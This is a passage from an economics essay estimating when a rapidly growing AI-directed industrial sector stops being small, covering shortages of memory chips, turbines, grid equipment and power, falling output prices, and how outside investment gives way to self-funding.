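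A buyer with a capped price has no reason to buy less when the open-market price rises, so the remaining buyers have to make all the cuts. In the short-run example, if half of the other buyers had capped prices, the new order would raise the open-market price by 29% instead of 20%. A large buyer whose contracts cap its prices can therefore shift much of the cost of its growth onto smaller customers.

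TrendForce estimated in July that DRAM supply would fall short of demand by only 1 to 2% in 2026 (*Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight*, 2026). This figure may understate the shortage because it presumably counts only the demand left unmet at the new, much higher prices. It would leave out the phones and PCs that manufacturers didn't make because memory was too expensive.

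### Advanced processors

The processors that run AI come from foundries, companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. Advanced manufacturing processes make up about 20 to 30% of foundry capacity, according to Evertiq's *AI boom set to push memory revenues far beyond foundry market* (2026). A buyer that used 10% of the world's foundry capacity, all of it advanced, would therefore use a third to a half of the advanced capacity. At TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, high-performance computing brought in about half of revenue in 2024. This category includes AI processors and other server and PC chips.

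By market share, AI companies are therefore at least as dominant here as in memory, yet prices have been much steadier. Evertiq attributes this to long-term contracts, which govern most foundry pricing. A supplier that keeps its price stable during a shortage has to ration its output another way, usually by making customers wait or giving them less than they asked for. A stable price is therefore weak evidence that a buyer is still small. A better test is whether the buyer could get 10% more at the same price and delivery date.

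### Turbines and grid equipment

Power equipment now has both higher prices and longer queues. The American company GE Vernova is one of the three main makers of large gas turbines. In the second quarter of 2026 it delivered 3 gigawatts of gas equipment and signed orders and reservations for 20, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*. It then had 116 gigawatts under contract. At that quarter's rate of delivery, the backlog would take almost ten years to clear, so the company has to expand its output substantially to meet its existing commitments.

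GE Vernova expects to have at least 130 gigawatts under contract by the end of 2026, 83 more than at the start of 2025, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд на фоне роста продаж*. It also expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025.

AI is only one cause of the turbine shortage. Data-centre operators make up about a fifth of the company's roughly 100 gas-equipment customers, and ServerNews gives no figure for their share of the capacity on order. Utilities also buy turbines, both to supply data centres and for unrelated reasons such as replacing old coal plants. The evidence that AI raised prices is therefore weaker for turbines than for memory.

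Data centres have a clearer role in the market for transformers and switchgear, the equipment that connects them to the grid. They placed $2.7 billion of the $6.3 billion in orders that GE Vernova's electrification business received in the second quarter of 2026, or about 43%. In the first half of 2026 they ordered more than twice as much from the business as in all of 2025. Its backlog of equipment orders reached $41 billion, up 69% in a year.

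This is one company's order book, and data centres' share of the world market is certainly lower, since China alone buys a lot of grid equipment from its own manufacturers. But other suppliers have long queues too. Buyers of large power transformers commonly waited two years or more in 2025. Trench, a German maker of high-voltage components, has orders worth nearly $5 billion and annual revenue of $1.4 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *GE Vernova Places High-Voltage, $9 Billion Bet on Energy Equipment*. That is about three and a half years of work, and some of its customers have booked deliveries for the 2030s.

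### Electricity

Electricity is a much larger market. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. With the short-run elasticities from the machine example, suddenly doubling that consumption would raise the price by only about 3% if the world had a single grid.

But electricity does not travel far, so the relevant market is usually regional. In Ireland, data centres already use about a fifth of the supply. On the same assumptions, quickly doubling their consumption would raise the price by more than half, because fewer other customers would be left to cut back. In parts of the United States, grids and power plants are reaching their limits, and some places have halted construction of new data centres, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger*.

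A sector that could build anywhere would avoid some of these local shortages by moving to places with spare power. Once it had used up that power, it would need new plants, which depend on turbines and transformers that are already scarce.

Binder expects electricity generation to grow relatively slowly even after full automation, because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital. In his model of the American economy, generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two. Suppose the world followed this path, and a sector that began with 1.5% of the world's electricity doubled its use every year. It would use 12% after four years and 24% after six, which is close to the 26% limit for a market with plenty of time to adjust and far past the 5% limit for a market without that time.

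### The markets compared

The table compares these markets. The AI buildout as a whole was below 1% of world output throughout the period.

| Input | Position of AI or data centres | Change in price | When more supply arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | Servers of all kinds over 60% of demand in 2027 | 5.5 times as high for a standard chip, October 2025 to September 2026 | Substantial output from new factories in 2028 |
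| NAND flash | Demand for data-centre drives up over 80% in 2026 | 4.4 times as high per bit in a year | Second half of 2027 |
| Advanced processors | About half of TSMC's revenue in 2024 from high-performance computing | Fairly steady under long contracts | Usually two to three years for a new factory |
| Gas turbines | About a fifth of GE Vernova's gas-equipment customers | Almost 50% higher per kilowatt in 2026 | Buyers have reserved production years ahead |
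| Transformers and switchgear | 43% of orders at GE Vernova's electrification business in one quarter | Higher prices, which helped GE Vernova's margins | Commonly two years or more for large transformers |
| Electricity | 1.5% of world use in 2024, about a fifth in Ireland | Varies by region | About four years for generation to double, in Binder's model |

DRAM prices began to rise sharply when the four largest cloud companies were spending about 0.35% of world output. AI 2027 sets the threshold at which a sector stops being small at half of world output, more than 100 times that share. Share of world output is therefore a very poor guide to when a sector stops being small in a specialised market. The size of the supplying market matters much more, because a market worth 0.14% of world output cannot comfortably serve a buyer that wants a large part of it within a year.

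Memory may be an unusually severe case. Memory makers had very low inventories when demand surged, and they could not quickly increase production. Other industries have more slack. Binder expects idle and underused factories to produce more once making physical goods pays better, which would give ordinary machinery a higher short-run supply elasticity than memory. An AI-directed sector would also spread its spending over a wider range of goods than a data-centre boom does, so it could grow larger before it dominated any one market. But it would also need large amounts of computing hardware, so it would probably face some of the same shortages.

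### Whether high prices bring enough new supply

A common reply is that shortages end on their own, because high prices make it profitable to expand production. Memory makers do have a strong incentive to expand. Micron forecast a gross margin of about 86% for its next quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit*, so making the chips would cost it only about 14 cents per dollar of sales.

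NAND flash supports the reply best. TrendForce expects new factories and weak consumer demand to loosen supply in the second half of 2027, roughly two years after memory prices took off. It also expects quarterly price increases for ordinary DRAM to shrink to between zero and 5% by late 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Even so, TrendForce's quarterly forecasts add up to a DRAM price 8 to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier, and prices would level off far above where they began.

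DRAM supply is slower to respond because makers have run out of quick ways to expand. They have been getting more from existing factories by moving to finer manufacturing processes and switching less often between products. New factories must be built and equipped, and processing the wafers then takes more time. TrendForce expects their output to start rising meaningfully in the second half of 2027 and to become substantial only in 2028. High-bandwidth memory, the kind attached to AI processors, also needs much more wafer area per bit than ordinary DRAM, so the new capacity used for it will yield fewer bits.

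Micron, which sells memory and has an interest in customers believing its forecast, expects the shortage to be worse in both 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. The head of Acer, which buys memory for its PCs, has predicted that PC prices will fall by late 2027 as Chinese chips enter the market. Both companies have a lot at stake in the memory market, but Micron's production plans are still informative. It expects its shipments to grow by a percentage in the low to mid 20s in each of the next two years.

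If output grew 23% a year, it would rise by about half in two years. Consider a buyer that starts with 17% of the market and doubles its purchases every year. After two years it would buy four times as much as at the start, and the increase would take up all the new output. If it started with 30%, it would take all the new output and more than half of what other buyers had been getting.

A buyer that starts with 50% of output has less than two doublings left. After one year it would want 100 of the 123 units produced, leaving 23 for other buyers instead of 50. After two years it would want 200 units when suppliers could make only about 151. It could not buy that many at any price, even if every other customer stopped buying. From then on its purchases could grow no faster than its suppliers' output.

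Higher prices could raise the 23% figure, but construction takes time. Tesla built its first Shanghai car factory in 168 days, during which a sector that doubles every year would grow by less than 40%. A DRAM maker that decided to build when prices took off in late 2025 and reached substantial output in early 2028 would have taken more than two years, and the same sector would have grown to about five times its original size. So the reply is much more convincing for equipment that an ordinary factory can make than for chips.

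Suppliers can shorten the delay by starting early if they know what the sector will want. GE Vernova's customers already make down payments to reserve places in its production schedule, and these payments and higher orders accounted for most of a $6.4 billion boost to its cash flow in one quarter. Cloud providers' multi-year memory contracts also give suppliers advance notice of demand. An AI-directed sector with reliable plans could go further and commit to purchases several years ahead.

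But a supplier would have to believe that orders will be eight times as large in three years, and invest accordingly. Memory makers have repeatedly built too much capacity in good years and suffered when prices collapsed. GE Vernova announced in October 2026 that it would double its share buyback programme to $20 billion, just after a quarter in which its backlog grew by $20 billion. The company evidently has more cash than it wants to spend on new factories. It is also buying Trench for $9 billion, a purchase that gives it control of existing production but does not by itself add any.

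The harm to the sector also depends on how much of its budget goes to the scarce input. Binder notes that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost do little to slow growth. If an input takes 1% of the budget, a tenfold rise in its price adds only 9% to total costs. But this holds only while the sector can still get the quantity it needs, and an input that starts out cheap may not stay cheap. Memory now takes nearly half of the cloud providers' capital spending, so doubling its price would add 47% to the cost of the same equipment.

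Cloud providers have so far kept growing by paying more and buying chips that would otherwise have gone into phones and PCs. A sector that doubled every year could do the same for a few years with each scarce input. After that, it would have to redesign its products to use less of the input, make the input itself, or grow no faster than its suppliers.

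## Selling output: when outside buyers run short

An AI-directed sector that cannot make its own memory chips or gas turbines has to buy them from outside suppliers. Investors can cover part of the bill for a time, but the rest has to come from sales. So the sector needs customers for as long as it depends on those suppliers, even if its planners care nothing about consumer markets.

AI companies are already in this position. Anthropic had commitments of $70.7 billion falling due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. That is about a year's revenue at its rate of earning then, and nearly all of its commitments are for computing and infrastructure. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). It also expects to triple its revenue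 to $105 billion in 2027, which implies about $35 billion in 2026, so customers pay for less than half of what the company spends.

### How extra sales lower the price

A large seller pushes its own price down, just as a large buyer pushes its price up. Let s be the seller's share of a market. When the price falls, customers buy more and rival producers cut their output. The demand elasticity the seller faces is therefore the large buyer's formula with supply and demand swapped:

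(e_demand + (1 − s) × e_supply) / s

With the short-run elasticities from the machine example, 0.3 for demand and 0.2 for supply, a seller with 1% of the market has almost no effect on the price. A seller with half the market faces a demand elasticity of 0.8, so selling 10% more lowers its price by about 11% and its revenue by about 2%.

The table shows what happens when a seller doubles its sales, with the original price and revenue set at 1.

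| Demand elasticity facing the seller | Price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2.6 | 0.77 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 1.87 |

Extra sales reduce revenue whenever the elasticity the seller faces is below one. By the formula above, this happens once the seller's share exceeds (e_demand + e_supply) / (1 + e_supply). That threshold is 42% with the short-run elasticities and 93% with the long-run ones (0.8 for demand and 2 for supply). It is higher in the long run because rivals have had time to leave the market. If customers' own demand elasticity is above one, extra sales raise revenue even for a monopolist.

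A sector that doubled its sales every year would give its rivals little time to leave, so the 42% figure is probably the better guide. Starting from 5% of a market, the sector would reach 42% in about three years. Ordinary growth in demand would not help much, because if a market grows 3% a year at constant prices, a seller that has 3% of it and doubles its sales takes all the growth.

### How the terms of trade limit growth

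The terms of trade are the price of what the sector sells divided by the price of what it buys. If they fall by half, the sector can buy half as many chips for each robot it sells.

*The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) presents a model in which this effect holds back fast-growing countries. In the model, each country makes products that no other country makes, whereas in Ventura's earlier theory countries made identical goods.

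In the newer model, a country that adds capital makes more of each of its products and has to find buyers for them. Let k be its capital, μ the number of different products it makes, Y world income and ε the elasticity of foreign demand. A country's exports have to pay for its imports, which gives terms of trade of

p = (μY / k)^(1/ε)

With ε at 2.6, doubling k lowers p by 23%. The country then earns less on new investment, because it uses imported components to build equipment and each unit of its exports now buys fewer of them. If traded components make up a fraction τ of production costs, the return on capital is proportional to p^τ. Acemoglu and Ventura set τ at 0.3, roughly the share of exports in the output of a typical rich country. Each doubling of capital then lowers the return by about 8%.

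A country that saves more than others therefore becomes richer than they are, but it does not grow faster forever. Its export prices fall until investing is no more attractive there than elsewhere, and then it grows at the same rate as the world.

This limit would take a long time to bind for a very productive sector. Suppose a sector's capital doubles eight times while the outside economy stays the same size. The sector then makes 256 times as many goods and sells them at 12% of the original price, so its revenue is about 30 times as high. The return on its capital falls by nearly half, so if it reinvests everything, its doubling time lengthens from one year to about two.

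This calculation goes beyond the model's assumption that every country is tiny relative to the world, since eight doublings would take a sector from 0.5% of world output to about half. The model also assumes that producers can use fewer imports when imports become expensive. If the sector instead needed chips in strict proportion to its output, its sales would have to triple with each doubling of production. A sector that began by selling 10% of its output would have to sell 15% after one doubling, 57% after four and 87% after five. A sixth doubling would require it to sell more than it made, so it would have to produce more of its own inputs before then.

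The elasticity of 2.6 comes from data on 79 countries between 1965 and 1985. A simple comparison of these countries shows no link between growth and the terms of trade. But a country whose products improve can grow quickly and charge more, which would hide the effect of accumulating capital. Acemoglu and Ventura therefore looked only at the extra growth expected of countries that started out poor for their levels of schooling and life expectancy. Each extra percentage point of this growth per year went with terms of trade that worsened by an extra 0.6 percentage points a year.

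The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.1 (elasticities from about 14 down to 2), and the paper calls the evidence preliminary. The estimate also comes from countries whose economies grew by a few per cent a year. Customers of a sector that doubled every year would have much less time to find uses for its products, so the elasticity might be lower.

The terms of trade would hold up much better if the sector kept adding new products. In the formula, p stays constant if μ grows as fast as k, because the country then makes more kinds of goods instead of more of each. In an extended version of the model, each product line needs a worker, and a country's supply of workers is limited, so its range of products cannot keep up with its capital. An AI-directed sector could build workers too, which may be the main reason to expect its prices to fall less than the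 historical estimate implies, at least while outside incomes remain large compared with its sales.

### Growth that makes the seller poorer

Acemoglu and Ventura assume that the demand elasticity is above one. This rules out the case in Bhagwati's *Immiserizing Growth* (1958), where a country's export prices fall so far that growth makes it poorer.

Suppose a sector makes 100 robots a year. It keeps 40, sells 60 at $50,000 each, and spends the $3 million on chips. The next year it makes 130, again keeps 40, and sells 90. If the demand elasticity is 0.5, the price drops to about $22,200 and revenue to $2 million. The sector has raised production by 30% but can buy a third fewer chips.

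In Bhagwati's analysis, this loss can happen only if foreign demand is inelastic, as in the example, or if growth reduces the country's own production of the goods it imports. An AI-directed sector would meet the second condition if its new robot factories took power and machine tools away from its few chip plants. The loss is more likely when a country makes little of what it imports and cannot easily switch to substitutes. That would probably be true of advanced chips for a young AI-directed sector, but less so as it built its own chip factories.

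The sector in the example could also have avoided the loss by selling 60 robots and keeping 70. Bhagwati made the general point in *Optimal Policies and Immiserizing Growth* (1969) that the paradox disappears if the country uses its market power by imposing a suitable tariff. A single planner could get the same result by capping sales. Rival companies, like the rival buyers of machines, would each ignore how their own sales affect the others, so the danger is greatest for a sector with many competing owners.

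Holding back sales prevents the loss but does not pay for more chips. Once robot revenue has peaked, the sector has to find something else to sell.

### How large the outside market is

World output was $118 trillion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Household consumption accounts for roughly 55% of it and investment for about 26%. Labour income, including self-employment earnings, equals about 52% of output. Consumption and labour income overlap because people pay for most of their consumption with earnings from work.

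AI revenue is still tiny compared with world output. Anthropic's was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026. OpenAI's was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Together they come to roughly 0.11% of world output, though the two companies count revenue differently. Their sales give some idea of what outsiders now pay for AI work, although neither company runs an AI-directed industrial sector.

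The table compares this $131 billion with several markets. The last column assumes that the revenue doubles every year and that the markets grow 3% a year.

| Market | Approximate size per year | AI revenue as a share | Years until the share is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | $65 trillion | 0.20% | 6.9 |
| Pay for labour | $61 trillion | 0.21% | 6.8 |
| Knowledge work, as Anthropic values it | Over $40 trillion | 0.33% | 6.2 |
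| Investment | $31 trillion | 0.42% | 5.8 |
| DRAM chips in late 2025, for comparison | $0.17 trillion | 79% | Already above 20% |

The figure for knowledge work comes from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* cautions that such a figure is not a sales forecast and is hard to verify independently. The figure is based on the value of work people do now. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the price and customers bought no more of it, they would spend $4 trillion instead of $40 trillion. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, they would buy about three times as much and spend about $13 trillion. Spending would stay at $40 trillion or more only if the elasticity were at least one.

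So far, buyers have kept spending more. Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI cut its prices sharply, yet its revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That rise is consistent with elastic demand, but OpenAI also released new models and may have taken customers from its rivals.

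OpenAI's revenue rate then stayed flat for two months, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections. This is only weak evidence that the market is filling up, because Anthropic's revenue rate rose 14% in October alone. Anthropic's growth has also slowed, from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, though 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple its revenue rate in a year.

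### Why labour is a broad market

A sector that sells one product soon becomes a large part of that product's market, but a sector that sells labour can spread its sales over construction, accounting, transport, medicine and thousands of other kinds of work. The world spends about 370 times as much on labour as it spent on DRAM in late 2025. A seller whose revenue doubled every year would take eight or nine years longer to reach a given share of the labour market than the same share of a market the size of DRAM's.

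Demand for labour in general is also more elastic than demand for most products. Under the same Cobb-Douglas assumption as before, with capital receiving a third of income, doubling labour without adding equipment lowers the price of labour by 21%, an elasticity of 3. When labour is cheaper, employers can use more of it to build more houses, inspect pipes more often, or run a machine at night.

Cunningham's *Taking AGI Literally* treats AI as an addition to the labour force. He starts with AI systems equivalent to 100 million people, which he thinks the world's AI chips could support in about 2030, and assumes their number doubles every year. The world has about 3.6 billion workers, so the AI systems would match them after a little over five years. If the amount of equipment stayed the same, the price of labour would then be 21% lower, and AI would earn as much as all human workers combined.

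Much of this market may not be open to AI at first. Companies buy little labour online today, and Cunningham used to take this as a sign that artificial labour would be worth little. He now thinks the reason is the quality of the labour sold online, because many people earn high pay for work they do over the internet.

Customers may also prefer human teachers or therapists even when AI is better. Cunningham replies that over the past two centuries people have switched from local musicians and furniture makers to recorded music and catalogues. This is good evidence about goods and entertainment but weaker evidence about care, where people may value the relationship itself. Still, a sector that needs money for chips does not have to sell every kind of service. Its planners would have reason to sell as little as possible, because a robot that works for an outside customer is not building factories.

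### Lost wages and human demand

When AI lowers the price of labour, it also lowers the pay of people who do the same work. In the example above, human workers together earn 21% less, but total income is 59% higher, so the world can afford to buy more. The extra income goes to the owners of the AI systems and the equipment.

Suppose a company replaces $100 of wages with $30 of AI services. The workers lose $100, the company's owners gain $70, and the AI-directed sector receives $30, which it spends on inputs. If the workers used to spend $90 of that $100 and the owners spend half of their gain, together they buy $55 less in consumer goods. The owners save the other $35. If someone borrows it to build factories, spending moves from clothes and restaurant meals to machines and construction. If nobody borrows it, total spending falls.

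A sector that sold machines or labour to businesses would therefore be less exposed than one that sold consumer goods. During an industrial boom, investors would probably put savings to use quickly because new factories would earn so much. Binder thinks more people could plausibly work in factories while the boom lasted, so wages might even hold up at first. Later, displaced workers could remain good customers if they owned shares in the sector or if governments taxed its profits and gave them the money.

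### Whether growth needs buyers at all

Some people doubt that production could double every year for long, because people would not want that many goods. One participant in an online discussion of these growth estimates asked who would be buying a new car every other day. The participant argued that firms make things only because some person ultimately wants the result, so as long as humans remain in control, production could grow only as fast as their wants.

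Another participant answered by comparing the situation to a computer game in which someone lands on an alien planet and builds automated factories that make more factories. The local animals have no use for the products, but this does not slow the builder. The builder has to deal with them only if they occupy something the builder needs, and could then trade with them or push them aside. Others pointed out that governments could use unlimited output for an arms race or for remaking the world to suit an ideology.

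The sceptic accepted that such growth was technically possible, but did not see it as the normal continuation of today's economy.

The analogy is right about a sector that makes all its own inputs, as Binder expects an autonomous one to do, because such a sector buys nothing from outside. The model from *The World Income Distribution* gives the same result. As the share of traded goods, τ, approaches zero, the return on capital stops depending on the terms of trade, and weak foreign demand no longer slows growth. But the analogy starts with factories that can already copy themselves, and a young sector would still have to sell output to buy chips.

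People could use far more than the world makes now, even if, as the sceptic argues, human owners who cared only about their own consumption would eventually have no reason to build more factories. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting new goods that cheap production would make possible, such as custom-built mansions.

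A sector that began at 0.5% of world output would need about 11 doublings to produce that much, about three more than it would need to match the outside economy. On this estimate, the sector would stop being small well before human wants ran out.

Most of the people who would benefit from the sector's goods are poor, and AI would make their labour less valuable. Unless they had land, minerals, shares or government support, they could buy little. Outside sales could therefore level off while billions of people still lacked good housing.

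An automated economy can serve people and grow quickly at the same time for a while. In Binder's estimate, a fully automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, as would the goods and services it supplied to people. At that rate, output would be ten times as high after about five and a half years. Growth beyond that would require new human wants or owners with another reason to expand. Binder expects competition to give them one, because a country or company that stopped reinvesting would fall behind its rivals, and a country with less industry could build fewer weapons.

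## Outside investment: when the sector begins to fund itself

A young AI-directed sector has almost no output to reinvest, so outsiders have to pay for most of its first factories, however eager its owners are to reinvest. Outsiders do this by lending to the sector or buying shares in it. They give up other physical goods as a result, since steel and cranes used for a robot factory cannot also be used for a block of flats. As the sector grows, its own production funds more of its expansion, and eventually funds more than outsiders do.

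### A model of seed investment

Binder, who also wrote *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses a toy model in that series to estimate how quickly a sector could grow from such a start. In the model, investors divert a fixed fraction of the economy's output each year into factories staffed entirely by robots. The factories use everything they make to build more factories.

Let K be the sector's capital, meaning its factories, machines and robots, and let Y be the yearly output of the outside economy, which stays constant. The maximum growth rate, g, is the fastest rate at which the sector can expand by reinvesting all its output. The seed-investment share, i, is the fraction of Y that outsiders put in. The sector's capital then grows by

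dK/dt = gK + iY

where gK is what the sector adds to itself in a year and iY is what outsiders add. If it starts with nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (iY / g)(e^(gt) − 1)

At first nearly all the sector's growth comes from outside investment. After a few years the exponential term dominates, and the sector grows at close to g. A larger i gives the sector a head start but does not change this long-run rate.

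Total output has doubled once the sector produces as much as the outside economy. The toy model assumes that the sector needs as much capital per dollar of output as the American economy does today. If this capital-output ratio is c, the sector needs K = cY, which it reaches after

t = ln(1 + gc / i) / g

In the series, this takes about five years when i is 13% and about twelve years when i is 0.1%. The calculations below use 0.6 a year for g and 3 for c, which give similar times of 4.5 and 12.5 years.

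Cutting outside funding by a factor of 130 thus delays the doubling by only eight years. The growth rate matters much more. If g were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the doubling would take 6.9 years with the larger contribution and almost 23 years with the smaller one.

### The funding crossover

The sector's net output is what it makes in a year after using up materials and replacing worn-out equipment. In the model this is gK, so

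gK = iY(e^(gt) − 1)

It matches the outside contribution, iY, when e^(gt) = 2, which happens after

t = ln 2 / g

The crossover time doesn't depend on the seed-investment share, because a larger contribution builds a proportionally larger sector but also raises the amount that sector has to match. With g at 0.6, the crossover comes after about 1.2 years, which is also the time the sector takes to double on its own.

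When the sector funds half its own growth, its net output is a fraction i of outside output, where i is the share of their output that outsiders contribute. If they contribute 13%, the sector is already a substantial industry by then, but if they contribute 0.1%, it is still only 0.1% of the size of the outside economy. Outsiders' share of new investment then falls quickly, to 30% after two years, 17% after three and 5% after five.

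Losing outside funds at the crossover would immediately halve the sector's growth rate, from 1.2 a year to 0.6. But it would delay the doubling of total output by only about a year, from 4.5 years to about 5.5, assuming investors had been contributing 13%. Money invested early has the longest time to compound, so later contributions add less and less.

In the model, a sector that lost its outside funding after six months would be smaller but would still double every 1.2 years, so the crossover is not a point of no return. A real sector might do worse, because six months of investment could leave it with robot factories but no steelworks or chip plants, and it would have to keep buying steel and chips.

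The crossover depends only on g, so each growth rate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* implies a date for it. "Round the clock" means factories run day and night, with realistic pauses for maintenance.

| Assumptions about the sector | g per year | Years to the funding crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Today's operating hours | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| Today's hours, with robots and computing ten times as costly | 0.33 | 2.1 |
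| Round the clock | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Round the clock, with structures productive only after two years | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| Round the clock, powered by solar panels and batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| Round the clock, with costlier mining and energy and shorter construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| The same, with owners consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

In the last row, g is the growth rate after consumption, and the crossover compares seed investment with the output the sector keeps. Payments to outside investors would have a similar effect. If the sector in the main example paid out half its net output as dividends, it would take 2.3 years to reinvest as much as outsiders put in. Its dividends would then also equal their yearly investment, so outsiders as a group would be contributing nothing on net.

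### Measuring the sector's output

The date when total output doubles depends on how one measures the sector's output. At today's capital-output ratio, $3 of capital produces $1 a year, so the sector matches the outside economy's annual output, Y, when its capital, K, reaches 3Y. But a sector that grows at a rate g of 0.6 a year by reinvesting everything must produce 60 cents of net output per dollar of capital, or $1.80 from $3. By this measure, the sector's output is gK, which equals Y when K is only 1.67Y.

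The table gives both dates for four levels of seed investment. The funding crossover comes after 1.2 years in every row.

| Seed investment, share of outside output | Comparable amount | Years to double total output, today's capital-output ratio | Years to double total output, measured as gK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Lower case in the toy model | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| 0.7% | Four largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, relative to world output | 9.3 | 8.3 |
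| 13% | American spending on structures, equipment and housing | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 26% | All investment in the world | 3.4 | 2.6 |

The second measure fits the model better, because g already describes how much the sector's capital produces. Today's ratio reflects a capital stock that includes many houses, shops and offices, and a sector of factories and power plants would own few of those. The two dates are about a year apart, roughly the time the sector takes to double.

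### Why the model stops at 13%

The 13% limit comes from the kinds of goods the American economy makes. Gross private investment is about 18% of GDP. Physical capital such as structures, equipment and housing accounts for about 13% of GDP, and most of the other 5% is software and research. Most of the remaining output is consumer goods and services, such as haircuts and restaurant meals, which can't be used to build a robot factory however much money investors have.

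Even 13% is a generous estimate, because it leaves the outside economy with no new equipment or buildings. Replacing worn-out equipment takes up more than half of American reinvestment in general. If it also takes up more than half of the 13%, outsiders can spare less than 6.5% of GDP before their own factories start to run down and the model's assumption that Y stays constant fails. An economy can put off replacing machines for a few years, but repairs and breakdowns would gradually reduce its output.

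The mix of goods also limits the seed investment. In an economy growing as fast as possible, machinery would make up about 17% of output. If the seed investment needed the same share, all the machinery America makes would support an i of only about 6.4%. Imports would relax this limit, and so would new machinery plants, which a boom would quickly make profitable.

Either correction roughly halves the seed investment, but this only lengthens the doubling of total output from 4.5 years to 5.6 and does not move the funding crossover. The toy model's conclusions are therefore fairly robust to even large errors in i.

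### Prices and the first factories

Prices are fixed in the toy model, so money worth 13% of outside output always buys that much capital. If the early price rises that Binder expects made equipment twice as expensive, the same money would buy half as much. Together with the halving above, this would cut the real contribution to about 3.3% of outside output, and total output would take 6.7 years to double.

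The assumption that everything is automated from the first day is harder to defend. Forethought expects an industrial explosion to begin with AI systems directing human workers, with fully autonomous robot factories following later. If the workers' wages took half of what the sector could otherwise reinvest, g would fall to 0.3, the funding crossover would come after 2.3 years, and total output would take 6.9 years to double even with i at 13%.

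A delay before the factories start working does less damage. Suppose investors contribute 13% a year, but nothing they build produces anything for the first two years. When the sector starts up, it has two years of investment in place, and its net output is already 1.2 times the yearly seed investment. The funding crossover moves from 1.2 years to two, and the doubling of total output moves from 4.5 years to 5.2. This assumes the early factories are still worth running when the robots are good enough, which is doubtful if designs improve quickly.

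Companies might also have expanded the production of chips, robots and power equipment before full automation arrived. This would shorten the delay, though nobody can say by how much.

All of this assumes that investors provide the money. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. The criticism applies to the toy model, where i is a number the modeller picks. Binder does give a reason to expect a high i. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would earn back its cost in six weeks, so he thinks capital would flood in. The payback period would lengthen as robots became common and lowered the price of labour, but even one many times longer could attract investors.

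### World saving as a ceiling

Saving is the part of income that people, companies and governments do not spend on consumption. A country can invest more than it saves by borrowing abroad, but the world has no one to borrow from, so world saving equals world investment, which is about $31 trillion a year.

The four largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 equals about 2.6% of the world's annual saving. If a buildout of this size relied entirely on outside money and doubled every year, it would need all of the world's saving after a little over five years. Half of that saving goes into replacing old capital, and if the buildout could use only the other half, it would reach the limit after about four years.

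A sector that funds itself avoids this ceiling, because the output it reinvests also counts as saving. If outsiders invested a steady 0.7% of their output, then after six years the sector's total investment would equal the outside economy's total saving, but outsiders would be providing less than 3% of that investment. The ceiling therefore matters mainly for a sector that stays unprofitable while it expands, or one whose owners try to grow it much faster than g.

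For a sector in one country, the limit would be tighter, since most national saving is invested at home. For the United States alone, the 13% cap is about $3.8 trillion a year, a little over 3% of world output. Capital spending by the four cloud companies already equals about a fifth of that cap, although some of it takes place abroad.

The ceiling can also rise. China has saved more than 40% of its GDP for two decades, far above the world average. If AI shifted income from workers to the owners of capital, who usually save a larger share of their income, world saving would rise even if no one changed their habits. But owners who expected to become very rich might start spending sooner, and interest rates would then have to rise further to attract the same funds.

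### How companies paid for AI construction in 2026

The current AI buildout gives some evidence of how savers respond when an industry's demand for their money suddenly rises a lot. Large technology companies have paid for most of the buildout with cash from their existing businesses, such as advertising, software and online shopping. In the toy model this is still seed investment, because those businesses' customers are in the outside economy.

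Bonds have paid for a growing part of the capital spending. By the end of November, Amazon had sold about $63 billion of them in 2026, Alphabet $45 billion, and Meta and Oracle $25 billion each, according to CFi.CN's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026), an unsigned market note. Without Oracle, which is not one of the four largest cloud companies, the sales equal about a sixth of those four companies' capital spending.

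A wider count in Mint's *The AI bond bonanza could be a big problem* (2026) gives a larger total, with companies having raised $456 billion for AI in public markets by August. Of this, $309 billion was investment-grade debt (bonds from borrowers with good credit ratings), compared with $136 billion in all of 2025.

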